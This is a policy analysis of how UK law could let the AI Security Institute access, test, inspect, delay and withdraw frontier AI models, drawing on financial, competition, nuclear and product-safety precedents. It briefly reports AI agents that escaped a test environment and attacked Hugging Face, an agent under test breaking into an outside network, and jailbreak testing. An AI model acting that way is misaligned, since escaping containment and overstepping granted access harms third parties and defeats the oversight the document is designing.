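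Section 348 of FSMA is a good model for protecting trade secrets. A regulator that receives confidential information may not disclose it without the consent of the person who supplied it and, if different, the person it concerns. The duty also binds the regulator's staff, contractors and experts, and anyone who obtains the information from them. It also covers skilled persons, who may not pass on confidential information without lawful authority, according to the FCA's *SUP 5.6 Confidential information and privilege*.

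Section 348 would need adapting for AISI in two ways. The section lets a regulator publish a summary if readers cannot identify the companies in it. There are so few frontier developers that readers might identify them anyway, so the Act should specify which safety findings AISI may publish under a company's name. AISI tests models jointly with its American counterpart, and would need express permission to share results with it. Developers should also have a duty not to train their models on AISI's questions, because doing so would leave the tests of little use.

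A developer might sue AISI if a test damaged its systems, and an outside company might sue if an agent under test broke into its network. Some tests could also produce material that it is a crime to make or possess. The notice could authorise what AISI does on the developer's computers, but it could not make it acceptable to break into anyone else's. The FCA is already immune from most damages claims over what it does in good faith, and AISI could reasonably have the same protection against claims by developers. Immunity from claims by outsiders is harder to justify, because they never agreed to take part in a test, and they should be able to claim compensation from the government. Individual testers would need a criminal defence limited to authorised work.

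### A developer that holds everything abroad

The hypothetical developer's weights, servers and engineers are all in the United States, and its London office may employ nobody who can log in to the model. The DMCC Act is useful here because it lets the CMA demand information stored outside the UK. If a designated company ignores the demand, the CMA can require access to its services, even those provided from abroad, but not to premises, equipment or individuals there. AISI could work within those limits because it needs to use the model, not enter the data centre. It could not compel a particular engineer in California to attend an interview, so the draft puts the duty to answer questions on the company.

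AISI should address the notice to the parent company, because the London office could truthfully reply that it does not control the model. In competition cases, the CMA can serve notices on companies abroad if they are under investigation or have a "UK connection", as McQuail, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. Overseas companies had challenged the CMA's older power in court, so AISI would be better off with a power that expressly covered companies abroad than with a general one whose reach it had to defend. Whether the parent would obey depends largely on the sanctions.

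American law is a more serious limit. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the June directive applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. AISI's non-American staff therefore could not have avoided it by travelling to San Francisco, and Anthropic could not have asked its British engineers to run the tests for them. The US government lifted the controls on 1 July, after about 13 working days. An order lasting that long would take about two-thirds of the hypothetical developer's timetable.

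Ofcom handles such conflicts sensibly. Where possible, it takes account of legislation that restricts what a company can provide, but the company has to identify the legislation and explain how it applies. AISI's notice could go a little further by requiring the developer, within two working days, to name any foreign law that prevented it from complying, apply for a licence if one was available, and provide whatever it still lawfully could. An informal request like the one reported in September would not count as a foreign law.

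This would distinguish a developer that cannot comply from one that does not want to, but it would not secure a licence. The University of Surrey, announcing a paper on the June controls, recommended that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A Commons committee had warned in July that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies" (quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). An access notice would at least reveal the problem early. In the hypothetical case, AISI would know by day 3 that an American order was blocking access, and ministers would have 17 working days to raise it with Washington before the model went on sale.

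## Inspection, entry and seizure

An access notice works only if the developer answers it honestly. If AISI suspects that a developer has left out a bad test result or supplied the hash of the wrong model, a second notice is unlikely to get an honest answer. Regulators in other industries can enter premises to inspect them, and can sometimes seize what they find.

### Workplace and nuclear inspectors

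Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, have some of the broadest powers. Section 20 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets an inspector enter premises without a warrant or advance notice at any reasonable time, or at any time if the situation may be dangerous. The inspector can take photographs, measurements and samples, copy documents, and question anyone who may have relevant information. The inspector can also order people to leave all or part of the premises undisturbed during the examination, so that an employer cannot repair a faulty machine before anyone has looked at it. Inspectors can also serve improvement and prohibition notices, under sections listed in an HSE booklet (2022).

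When an article or substance appears to have caused danger, or to be likely to, an HSE inspector can have it dismantled or tested, and can destroy it if necessary. This power goes further than those in the Acts behind the draft access notice. The inspector controls the test, whereas the CMA can order a company to perform one and Ofcom can watch one.

The Act's conditions for such tests would suit AI well. The inspector must first consult appropriate people about the dangers of the test, a sensible rule for AISI after its incident in July. The person responsible for the premises can ask to be present, unless the inspector thinks this would prejudice the safety of the state. AISI could use a similar exception to keep weapons-related questions from the developer.

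Ministers have applied section 20 to other hazards, including genetically modified organisms, explosives and sites at risk of major chemical accidents. Applying it to AI would take more redrafting, because the section deals with premises and the physical things found there. A server is clearly an article, but a court might not accept that the model weights stored on it are articles too.

Nuclear regulators inspect sites continually instead of waiting for something to go wrong. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses each site and assigns inspectors who visit it regularly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear power plants. The operator must give them an office and the same access as its regular employees, and staff must not warn each other that an inspector is coming.

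An inspector who is at a nuclear site every week learns what normal operation looks like and does not have to know in advance which document to demand. AISI would benefit from the same familiarity. But a reactor stays in one place and needs a licence to run, whereas an AI developer can train a model in another country and needs no British licence to do so. The nearest equivalent for AI would be evaluators embedded in a developer by agreement, and AISI would probably need them in California rather than London.

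### Entry by the CMA and Ofcom

The CMA's powers mainly cover documents and data. Section 27 of the Competition Act 1998 allows an officer to enter business premises without a warrant during an investigation, after giving two working days' notice. The CMA can skip the notice if it reasonably suspects that a company under investigation occupies the premises. The officer can require people to produce and explain documents, but cannot search the premises or use force under this section.

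To force entry and search, the CMA needs a warrant from the court or the Competition Appeal Tribunal under section 28, *Power to enter business premises under a warrant*. It must show reasonable grounds for suspecting that relevant documents are on the premises, and that the company has failed to produce them, would hide or destroy them if asked, or has kept an officer out. The warrant also lets it copy what it finds. It can take originals if it cannot practicably copy them on the spot or needs to protect them from interference, and can keep them for three months.

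The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction* on these warrants requires sworn evidence and provides for keeping the court documents confidential, so a company may not know about the search until officers arrive. The ministry's model form, *Competition Act Warrant* (2025), advises the occupier to consult a solicitor.

The CMA can also search a home under section 28A (*Power to enter domestic premises under a warrant*), but only with a warrant. This could matter for AI companies, whose staff often work from home.

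The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* extended the grounds for a business warrant to documents "accessible from" the premises, which McQuail and colleagues describe as an extension to cloud storage. An officer in London could therefore demand a file from a server in California if someone in the London office could open it. The Act's *Digital Markets* part includes a separate warrant for cases where the CMA's other investigation powers have failed or would fail.

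Ofcom's powers come from section 107 and Schedule 12 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Without a warrant, Ofcom must give seven days' notice and can enter only premises that it believes a provider uses for a regulated service. It can require the occupier to run a specified test during the visit. To get a warrant, Ofcom must have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and to believe that relevant evidence is on the premises. It must also show that the company has obstructed it, that giving notice would defeat the purpose, or that the matter is urgent. Its officers can then use reasonable force, seize equipment and bring outside experts, but they cannot enter a home.

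Ofcom says the threshold for entering premises is high and that it does not expect to enter them often. If officers arrive with a warrant and the company has no lawyer in the building, the officers may wait a reasonable time for one. While they wait, they can seal filing cabinets or suspend external email to protect the evidence.

Ofcom can also audit a provider to check whether it is complying or to assess the risk that it will not. This would be a good way to examine a developer's security or monitoring, because Ofcom does not have to suspect a breach and can make the provider pay reasonable costs. But it can interview only willing staff, and it must give 28 days' notice. That is 20 working days, so an audit of the hypothetical developer could not start until its model was about to go on sale.

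### What an inspector could find

Suppose that, besides its London office, the hypothetical developer rents servers in a British data centre to give UK customers faster service. An inspector with a warrant like the CMA's would find different things at the two sites.

| | London office | UK data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Whatever office accounts can open, perhaps mostly sales and customer records | Records of customers' use of the model, but probably not of its training |
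| Internal evaluation results | Reports and messages that London staff have received | Probably none |
| Staff to interview | Policy, legal and sales staff | Technicians, who may work for the data centre's owner |
| Credentials | Staff logins, probably without access to the model's internals | Possibly keys that servers use to load a model |
| Model weights | Almost certainly none | Probably an encrypted copy of a model already on sale |

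The internal evaluation results could be the most valuable of these. If a policy manager in London had received a draft risk assessment that differed from the one AISI got, a search might find both versions. Messages about the changes could help show whether the developer meant to mislead AISI.

Seizing a model's weights would be of little use to AISI. A copy can take up a terabyte or more, and AISI would need specialised hardware and probably the developer's own software to run it. The CMA and Ofcom can demand electronic information in a "visible and legible" form, but this is useful for emails, not for hundreds of billions of numbers. Under a warrant, Ofcom's officers may operate the company's equipment to extract information, but this would not let them spend a week attacking a model's safeguards. Taking the weights away would also expose them to theft.

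Officers can require people on the premises to give reasonable assistance, which could include opening a specified file. An engineer's login might also give officers access to systems abroad, but using it to run experiments on an American server would be much harder to justify than opening a file, and might be an offence under American law.

Seizing a server from a data centre could also cut off other customers who have nothing to do with the investigation, and the server might contain their data as well as the developer's.

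### Seize and sift

A laptop from the London office would probably contain much more than the inspector was entitled to take. Under the Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001, officers who cannot practicably sort the material on the premises can take all of it and sort it elsewhere, a power lawyers call "seize and sift". They must base that decision on practical matters, such as the time, people and equipment that sorting on the premises would require. These rules apply to CMA and Ofcom warrants.

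The officers must leave a written notice of what they have taken. They must examine the material as soon as reasonably practicable and return anything they have no right to keep. The Act treats copying as seizure, so these duties also apply if they clone a hard drive and leave the laptop behind.

Officers can take a device that contains some legally privileged emails, but they must return the privileged material as soon as reasonably practicable. If separating it would make the rest less useful, they can keep it, but they may examine or use it only as far as using the rest requires.

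The company can ask a judge to order the return of its property. If it claims that material taken for sifting contains privileged documents that officers should return, they must stop examining or copying the material until the company consents or the judge gives directions. A developer 20 working days from releasing a model could probably use such a claim to keep AISI from reading a laptop until the model was released. A search would therefore be more useful for preserving evidence for a later penalty or prosecution than for finding out before release whether a model was safe.

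### Compelled answers and self-incrimination

The rule against self-incrimination broadly prevents prosecutors from convicting people with testimony that the state forced them to give. Parliament can still require people, including engineers, to answer an inspector's questions, but it often restricts how prosecutors may use their answers.

Under section 20 of the 1974 Act, an inspector can require someone to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true, but a prosecutor cannot use those answers as evidence against that person or their spouse or civil partner. The protection does not extend to the person's employer, so an engineer's answers could help convict the company. Schedule 12 to the Online Safety Act has no similar clause, so an employee questioned during an Ofcom search would have to rely on the general law.

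Government inspectors compelled Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of Guinness, to answer questions about a takeover, and prosecutors then used his answers at his trial. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this had made the trial unfair. However, it said the right not to incriminate oneself did not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents obtained under a warrant.

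The privilege against self-incrimination should not protect a developer's logs, test results and model weights, because they already exist. Passwords are less straightforward because an employee has to reveal them. In 2008 the Court of Appeal compared the key to encrypted files to the key to a locked drawer, which suggests that a court would often allow an investigator to demand a password.

Companies also have some protection. In competition cases, the CMA cannot force a company to admit that it has broken the law, but it can demand facts and existing documents. Under the same rule, AISI could ask a developer what a model scored in a biology test and who saw the result, but could not make the developer admit that it had concealed the score illegally.

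An AI statute should probably copy the protection in section 20. AISI would usually care more about finding out what happened than about prosecuting individual engineers, and engineers would have less reason to withhold information if prosecutors could not use their answers against them. The protection should not cover lies to inspectors.

### When AISI would need a warrant

Entry would add little to an ordinary pre-deployment test. AISI would need the developer's engineers to answer questions and restore access when something failed, possibly for weeks. Officers can order someone to unlock a laptop, but they would struggle to get that kind of help from engineers by supervising them on site.

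Distance is a bigger obstacle, because Ofcom's powers of entry apply only to premises in the UK, and a British warrant would not authorise entry to an office in San Francisco. The Online Safety Act does let Ofcom require someone outside the UK to attend an interview, which could be useful for questioning the people who built a model. But an engineer with no plans to visit Britain could ignore the summons at little risk.

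A warrant would be much more useful if AISI suspected concealment. Suppose that on day 3 a former employee says the developer removed an alarming biological weapons result from the report it gave AISI. A notice demanding the original report would warn the developer that AISI knew about the removal. A search of the London office the next morning might find the original in someone's inbox. It might also find nothing, since the developer may never have sent the original to London.

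A power to preserve evidence would be easier to use across borders. HSE inspectors can order that a workplace be left undisturbed, and the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* includes a duty to preserve information. For AI, every access notice could require the developer to keep the tested model, earlier saved versions, evaluation results and relevant logs. The duty would apply to the company rather than its premises, so it would also cover records in California. It could not physically prevent deletion, but unexplained gaps in the records would give AISI grounds to investigate further.

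Parliament should limit entry to cases where there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and a notice has failed or would probably lead to evidence being lost. It would be better for a separate enforcement body to apply for the warrant, because a developer is unlikely to speak freely to AISI testers who have recently searched its office. AISI could still lend specialists to identify the relevant files, working under supervision as outside experts do in an Ofcom search.

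## Powers to delay a release or attach conditions to it

An access notice that gives AISI ten days to test a model is of little use if the developer can release the model after five. The notice would need to come with a standstill, which is a rule that bars an act for a set period or until a regulator has finished its review. British law already makes companies wait before they open a bank, sell a new medicine or buy a defence manufacturer. These rules differ in how long the wait lasts and what happens to a company that ignores it.

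### Four ways to make a company wait

The strictest method is pre-clearance, which makes an act unlawful until a regulator approves it. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (FSMA), a company needs authorisation or an exemption to take deposits or manage investments in Britain. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has assessed its quality, safety and effectiveness and granted a marketing authorisation.

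In both systems the applicant has to persuade the regulator. A drug company can do this because it knows roughly which trials the MHRA expects. Nobody has an equivalent list for frontier models, so if developers had to prove that a model was safe, pre-clearance would probably become either a ban or a formality. Ministers do not seem to object to pre-clearance itself. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* quotes Lord Holmes as saying that government amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them.

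A lighter method is to make the company notify the government and wait. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* requires this of a buyer that takes more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive sectors, including AI. The government then either clears the deal or opens a full assessment. This is technically also a form of approval, because the buyer may not complete the deal without clearance, but the buyer does not have to prove that the deal is harmless, and the government usually allows it. According to the law firm TLT, only 7.2% of the notifications the government reviewed in the period covered by the Act's 2023 annual report went on to further assessment.

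A call-in power lets the government select a particular case for review where there is no general duty to notify. The same Act allows this if the minister reasonably suspects that a deal, including one that is only "in progress or contemplation", may create a risk to national security. Similarly, companies do not have to ask the CMA's permission to merge, but it can investigate a merger before or after it happens. Call-in spares most companies any paperwork, but it works only if the regulator hears about the case in time.

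A call-in does not necessarily stop a release, so the regulator may also need the power to hold the release while it investigates. In merger cases, the CMA uses initial enforcement orders under the Enterprise Act 2002, which generally require the merging companies to keep their businesses separate. The CMA sees these orders as having much the same effect as the automatic standstill in countries with compulsory merger notification, according to Clifford Chance's *Competition and Markets Authority fines Facebook £50.5 million for repeated breaches* (2022). Ministers can make similar orders in national security cases, as the law firm Ashurst explains.

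| Method | UK example | Clock | If the company goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-clearance | Authorisation of financial firms | Six months for a complete application under the original Act; ministers said in 2025 that they would cut this to four | It commits a crime, and customers can usually escape their contracts |
| Pre-clearance | Marketing authorisation for medicines | 210 days, excluding time the company spends answering questions | It commits a crime |
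| Notify and wait | Acquisitions in sensitive sectors | 30 working days after the government accepts the notice | The acquisition is void, and the buyer risks a fine or prosecution |
| Call-in | Other acquisitions with national security risks | 30 working days, then 45 more if necessary, then longer by agreement | Usually lawful without an interim order, but ministers can later unwind the deal |
| Call-in | Mergers that may harm competition | 40 working days, then normally up to 24 weeks | Usually lawful without a hold order, but the CMA can later require a sale |
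| Interim hold | Initial enforcement order | No fixed period; it can last as long as the review | The CMA can fine it up to 5% of worldwide turnover or go to court |

Making a prohibited act void works well for acquisitions, because the law can treat the buyer as never having owned the shares. It would be much less effective against the release of a model. Parliament could make the developer's contracts with British customers unenforceable, as it has for unauthorised financial firms, and customers could then ask for their money back. But that would not undo a cyberattack carried out with the model or delete downloaded copies.

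The Act's treatment of mistakes is easier to copy. If a buyer fails to notify, the government can still review the deal and validate it retrospectively. A developer that honestly thought an update was too small to report could have a similar way to correct the mistake.

### Facebook, Giphy and the £50.5 million fine

The best-known breach of a hold order followed Facebook's $400 million purchase of Giphy, a library of short animated images. Facebook completed the purchase on 15 May 2020, and the CMA imposed an initial enforcement order on 9 June, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Facebook fined over £50 million by CMA* (2021). The order required the companies to keep competing as though they had not merged, and Facebook to send the CMA regular updates on its compliance.

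Facebook sent updates but left out much of what the CMA had asked for, despite repeated warnings. It challenged the order in two courts and lost in both. In October 2021 the CMA fined it £50 million for deliberately withholding the information, and another £500,000 for twice changing its chief compliance officer without consent. The largest previous fine for breaching such an order had been £325,000, according to Simmons & Simmons' *CMA fines Facebook £50.5m* (2021).

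Facebook broke the CMA's order by preventing the CMA from checking whether it had integrated Giphy, so the CMA did not have to prove that it had secretly done so. A hold on an AI model should work the same way, because AISI would find it hard to discover from outside whether a developer had quietly given the model to a few large customers. The hold could require the developer to send a signed weekly list of everyone outside the company with access, and a missing or incomplete list would itself be a breach.

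The timing is less encouraging. The CMA issued its order 25 days after the purchase and imposed the fine 16 months after the order. It could tolerate these delays because Giphy still existed as a business that could be sold, and Facebook, by then called Meta, eventually had to sell it. A hold on a model has to start before release and cannot depend mainly on a fine that arrives more than a year later.

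### The national security timetable applied to a model

Suppose Parliament copied the timetable in the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* and the hypothetical developer notified the government on day 1. The initial review could take 30 working days. If the government then called in the release, it would have 30 more for an assessment and a further 45 if it found a risk that needed more work. The full process would take 105 working days, or 21 weeks, before any extension by agreement, so a model due for release on working day 20 would be 17 weeks late.

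Twenty-one weeks (147 days) is a very long time in this industry. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. Seventeen models led the index between February 2024 and June 2026. They held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days. Several competitors could therefore overtake the world's best model while it was under review.

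The comparison somewhat exaggerates the commercial damage. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when it is within the margin of error, and not all customers leave a model when a slightly better one appears. But a long hold would also be bad for safety testing, because the developer would probably keep improving the model while it waited, and the results might then describe a version it did not intend to sell.

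The government would not use the whole 105 days in most cases. HFW's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 One Year On* gives early averages of three working days to process a notification and 24 to decide whether to call it in. At that pace, the developer would miss the hypothetical release date by about a week and a half even if the government had no concerns.

### How long testers need

There seems to be no agreed minimum time for testing a frontier model, partly because the tests vary so much in length. AISI's cyber challenge in July took four days, while its search for a universal jailbreak has taken hours. Testing how far a model helps inexperienced people with laboratory work could take months, because someone has to recruit and supervise the participants. No practical hold on a release would last that long, so AISI would have to start such studies on earlier versions of the model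 or finish them after release.

A basic hold of 15 working days would cover the ten days of testing in the draft access notice and the five days after testing. In the hypothetical case, AISI would get access on day 6 and the hold would end on day 20, so a developer that cooperated would lose no time.

The hold should start when AISI has the access it asked for, not when the developer submits a form. A developer that supplied a suitable version only on day 16 would have to wait until day 30. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, the review period starts only after the government has accepted the notice, and the government can reject one that lacks enough information. AISI would need its own deadline, perhaps two working days, to tell the developer what was missing. Otherwise it could prolong a hold indefinitely by finding fault with the paperwork.

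Some test results would justify a longer hold. If AISI found on day 14 that the model could plan a serious biological attack, the developer might need several weeks to fix the problem, and AISI would then have to retest the model. One extension of 20 working days would bring the total hold to 35 working days, or seven weeks. That is as long as the typical model has stayed in the lead, so AISI should have to produce evidence of a specific danger before it gets the extension.

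The national security rules already require stronger grounds for longer delays. A minister needs only reasonable suspicion to call in a deal, but must reasonably believe there is a risk before adding the 45 days. To agree a further extension with the buyer, the minister must be satisfied that a risk is more likely than not. AI testers could rarely give a meaningful probability of a catastrophe, so they would do better to apply the "more likely than not" standard to something they can measure, such as whether a novice using the model could complete a dangerous task.

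A Commons committee has proposed a power to delay deployment. Anthropic would set a much higher bar in the United States. Under the draft federal bill it has shared with members of Congress, the government could block a model only if it could foresee a disaster in the near future, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers would count. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to stop the release, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A threshold like this is reasonable for an indefinite ban but would make little sense for a 15-day hold, since testing is meant to find out whether such a danger exists.

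### If the regulator says nothing

AISI might miss the deadline because it was short of staff or could not agree on what the results meant. British statutes differ on what happens then. The national security regime lists the ways a minister can approve a notifiable acquisition, and missing the deadline is not one of them. The government would breach its duty by answering late, but the buyer still could not safely complete the purchase. Under FSMA, by contrast, if the regulator does not decide within the assessment period whether someone can buy a large stake in a bank or insurer, the law treats the regulator as having approved the purchase.

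Treating silence as refusal would be dangerous in AI regulation because an understaffed or nervous regulator could ban a model by doing nothing. Less obviously, treating silence as approval would let a developer advertise a missed deadline as official clearance.

A better rule would let the hold expire. The developer could then release the model, but the law would not treat it as approved, and AISI could continue testing. To extend the hold, AISI would have to ask in writing before the deadline and give reasons, which a court could review. Developers would gain little by stalling, since the time limit would not start to run until they provided access.

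### Releasing a model with conditions

A regulator that can only permit or forbid a release will probably permit almost everything, because most test results raise some concern but not enough to justify a ban. The power to attach conditions would give it an intermediate option. Existing pre-clearance systems offer good precedents. British regulators sometimes authorise a new bank before it is fully ready, but typically let it take only £50,000 in deposits until it has finished building its systems. The MHRA can approve a medicine for an unmet need on incomplete evidence, provided the company keeps collecting data.

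Suppose AISI finds that the hypothetical developer's model answers dangerous chemistry questions after four hours of skilled prompting, but its other results are acceptable. The developer could release the model on day 20 with long chemistry tasks disabled, and only to businesses whose identity it had checked. It could open the model to the public once AISI had confirmed that the filter could withstand, say, 40 hours of the same attack. The condition would specify the result and let the developer choose the method, since its engineers know the system better and any technique that Parliament or AISI prescribed would soon be out of date.

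Developers already stage some releases voluntarily. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind among the models that went only to selected organisations. A staged release lets the developer and AISI watch how people use the model while it has few users, but it also gives the first customers an advantage. Anthropic's first customers for Mythos 5.1 were all American, and a British rule that required staging could give developers an excuse to serve British customers last. The conditions should therefore restrict access by type of customer or use rather than by country.

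Conditions also need to cover changes to the model, because a developer could pass the tests with a cautious version and then make it less cautious. Requiring a new hold for every update would be unworkable, since developers change their products constantly. Medicines law deals with a similar problem by sorting changes according to risk. A manufacturer can make some minor changes and tell the MHRA afterwards, but it needs approval for major ones.

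Further training that substantially raises a model's score on a dangerous capability test should count as a major change. So should giving the model a powerful new tool, such as unrestricted internet access, or weakening a filter that AISI tested. AISI could retest only the abilities that the change was likely to affect, perhaps in five working days. A correction to the model's grammar would need only an entry in the next regular report.

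### What counts as a release

A rule that applied only when a model went on public sale would be easy to avoid. The developer could call the product a preview and give it to 500 corporate customers months before a public launch. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* treats an acquisition that takes place over several days as happening on the last day. An AI statute should do the reverse and treat the release as happening when the first outside customer gets access. It would need an exception for contracted testers, or the developer could not bring in outside safety experts before AISI had finished.

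Internal use is harder to deal with. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, so a hold on releases would not have stopped them. But a ban on running a model internally would also prevent the safety tests that show what it can do. It would be more practical to require notice when a developer starts using a new model for riskier work, such as writing code for its own systems or acting on the open internet. AISI could then ask questions and, in an exceptional case, call it in.

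Britain would also have less leverage over internal use. The national security regime covers foreign companies that do business in the UK or supply goods or services to people there, and the same test would work for a hold on sales to British customers. But a Californian company running a model in its own data centre may not be supplying anything to Britain. Parliament could still require companies to give notice of internal use as a condition of selling the finished model in the UK, though a company might be tempted to describe its internal work as harmless.

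Read literally, the 2021 Act may already apply to some AI licences. It covers "algorithms" and "software", and a business can gain control of such an asset by acquiring a right to use it. A British bank that licensed a frontier model might meet that definition. However, the Act would be a very awkward way to stop a release, because the minister would have to give the call-in notice to the bank, as the acquirer, and a model with thousands of business customers would involve thousands of acquisitions.

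### The cost of delay

The main objection to any hold is that British users would get new models late or not at all. GovAI examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 7% reached the UK later than the United States or not at all, compared with 11% for the EU. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases of delay or non-release to regulation, mostly data protection law.

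Smith (2026) cites these percentages in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* to argue against a government amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers inspect and test AI models. The percentages support that argument less than they appear to, because Britain never had to wait for the model at the top of Epoch AI's index, and neither Britain nor the EU had a late or missing public release in the first five months of 2026. GovAI also found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models were not yet enforceable when the data ended.

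The study also cannot show what effect a testing hold would have. Many of the past delays happened because companies were unsure how data protection law applied to them, whereas a hold would have a known end date. But a hold would apply to the frontier models that Britain has so far received on time. Meta delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in the UK, roughly twice the average, so some developers may be much more willing than others to leave a small market.

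Delaying a release would also create security risks. Smith notes that researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used by 70% of websites. If Britain alone held back a model with strong cyber skills, attackers in other countries could use it against British companies before those companies could use it to defend themselves. AISI could reduce this risk through a staged release that gives security teams early access.

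The direct cost to the developer is probably modest. Suppose the hypothetical developer earns 5% of its revenue, or £2 billion a year, in Britain, and a tenth of that depends on having the new model. The 20-day extension would cost it about £15 million. Leaving aside the cost to customers, the extension would be worthwhile if it had at least a 1.5% chance of preventing £1 billion of damage. Nobody can estimate that chance with much confidence, but it would be lower if the model were on sale everywhere else, because a British hold does not stop a criminal in another country from using it.

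The case for a hold is strongest when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because it cannot recall downloaded copies the way it can switch off a model it hosts. For published weights, a hold limited to Britain would be almost useless, since anyone in Britain could download a file published in California. The hold would have to cover publication worldwide. There is some precedent in the CMA's hold orders, which often apply to a company's global activities, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But Facebook had a large British business to protect, and a developer that gives its model away may have no British revenue to lose.

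## Powers to restrict or withdraw a model already in use

Holding back a model's release doesn't protect against dangers that testers find afterwards. Suppose AISI learns, three weeks after the hypothetical developer's model goes on sale, of a prompt that makes the model give usable instructions for producing a nerve agent. The developer might have promised to act on a convincing warning, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, but no British body has a power designed to force it to.

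Regulators in other industries have the power to stop dangerous work, restrict a financial firm's business and take unsafe goods off the market, sometimes within a day.

### Who decides, on what test and how fast

| Power | Who decides | Test | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement notice (Health and Safety at Work etc. Act, section 21) | An inspector | Someone is breaking safety law, or has broken it and will probably do so again | At least 21 days to put things right |
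| Prohibition notice (section 22 of the same Act) | An inspector | An activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury | Immediately, if the inspector chooses |
| Own-initiative requirement (FSMA, section 55L) | The FCA | A firm is likely to fail the conditions of its authorisation, or the requirement would advance an FCA objective such as consumer protection | Immediately, if the FCA reasonably considers this necessary |
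| Suspension notice (General Product Safety Regulations 2005) | Usually a council's trading standards officers | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the safety rules | Immediately, for as long as the safety checks take |
| Withdrawal notice (same Regulations) | The same officers | Reasonable grounds to believe a product is dangerous | Normally only after the company's own action has fallen short |
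| Recall notice (same Regulations) | The same officers | The product is dangerous, consumers already have it, and nothing milder would be enough | Seven days' warning, unless the risk is serious and urgent |
| Business disruption measures (Online Safety Act, sections 144 to 147) | A court, at Ofcom's request | Usually a continuing breach; for an interim order, a likely breach and a risk of harm too serious to wait | No fixed timetable |

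The prohibition notice is the best template for AI because the inspector does not have to show that anyone has broken the law. A developer that learned of the nerve agent prompt only after release may have complied with every rule. An inspector could not serve that developer with an improvement notice, which requires a breach, until Parliament had made a rule covering the case. A prohibition notice also sets out what the company must fix before it can resume, and it stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal suspends it.

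Section 22 would still need rewriting. It suits dangers that an inspector can see, such as an unguarded machine. Its threshold of "serious personal injury" would cover a nerve agent but perhaps not a cyberattack that closed the banks. An AI version would have to list the harms that count, and it should require the official to cite a test result that someone else can reproduce.

The FCA's power is wider still, but it applies only to firms that need its permission to operate. In June 2021 the FCA used it to stop Binance Markets Limited, a cryptocurrency exchange's London company, from doing regulated business without the FCA's written consent. British customers could still use Binance's main website, because a different company in the group ran it. An order against the hypothetical developer should therefore go to the parent company, like the access notice.

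Product safety law has the most developed system for dealing with things people have already bought, but it is doubtful whether a chatbot counts as a product under the General Product Safety Regulations 2005. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers write new product rules and defines a product as a tangible item, so those rules could cover a talking toy and the software inside it, but not a model people reach through a website.

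Business disruption measures are the only ones in the table that do not need the offender's cooperation. A service restriction order requires other companies, such as payment firms, advertising networks and search engines, to stop dealing with a service. If that would not be enough, an access restriction order can require internet providers and app stores to block it. However, a very dangerous AI model could fall outside these powers. The service must be one that the Online Safety Act regulates, which for a chatbot depends on its features, and Ofcom must show an actual or likely breach of the Act.

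### A model on the developer's own service

Suppose Parliament has created a prohibition notice for AI, and the regulator serves one on the hypothetical developer. The developer has 24 hours to stop the model from answering the nerve agent prompt or, if it can't, to move its British users back to the previous model.

Restricting or withdrawing a model in the UK should be technically easy. The model runs on the developer's servers, so customers have nothing to return, and the developer can identify most British customers from billing details and internet addresses. In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. After a restriction, AISI could open an ordinary account and check whether a prompt that worked before still works.

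A mistaken order would do limited damage. If £200 million of the developer's annual British revenue depends on the new model, as in the earlier example, withdrawing it for a week would cost the developer about £4 million.

Some British users would get around the order by hiding their location with a virtual private network, and customers abroad would keep access to the model. Only a worldwide withdrawal would prevent both, but the developer might reasonably object to a British official deciding what Americans can use.

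If the developer ignored the notice, the regulator could ask a court for orders like those in the Online Safety Act. These would require payment firms to stop processing British subscriptions, app stores to remove the app and internet providers to block the website. These companies have British businesses to protect, so they are easier to compel than a developer in California. But the block would also cut off the developer's older and safer models, and stopping payments would not affect people who use the free version.

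### A model inside other companies' products

Suppose 3,000 British businesses have built the model into their own products, including a bank's fraud checks and a hospital's appointment system. Most of these products send requests to the developer's servers. The developer could cut those products off immediately, but they would all fail or behave differently at the same time. Switching them to the previous model would be less disruptive, though the hospital would want to test the change first.

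The notice should therefore treat the dangerous function separately from the rest of the model. The developer could block chemistry requests within 24 hours, which few customers of an appointment system would notice. If the block proved inadequate, the developer could give its business customers, say, five working days to move to another model.

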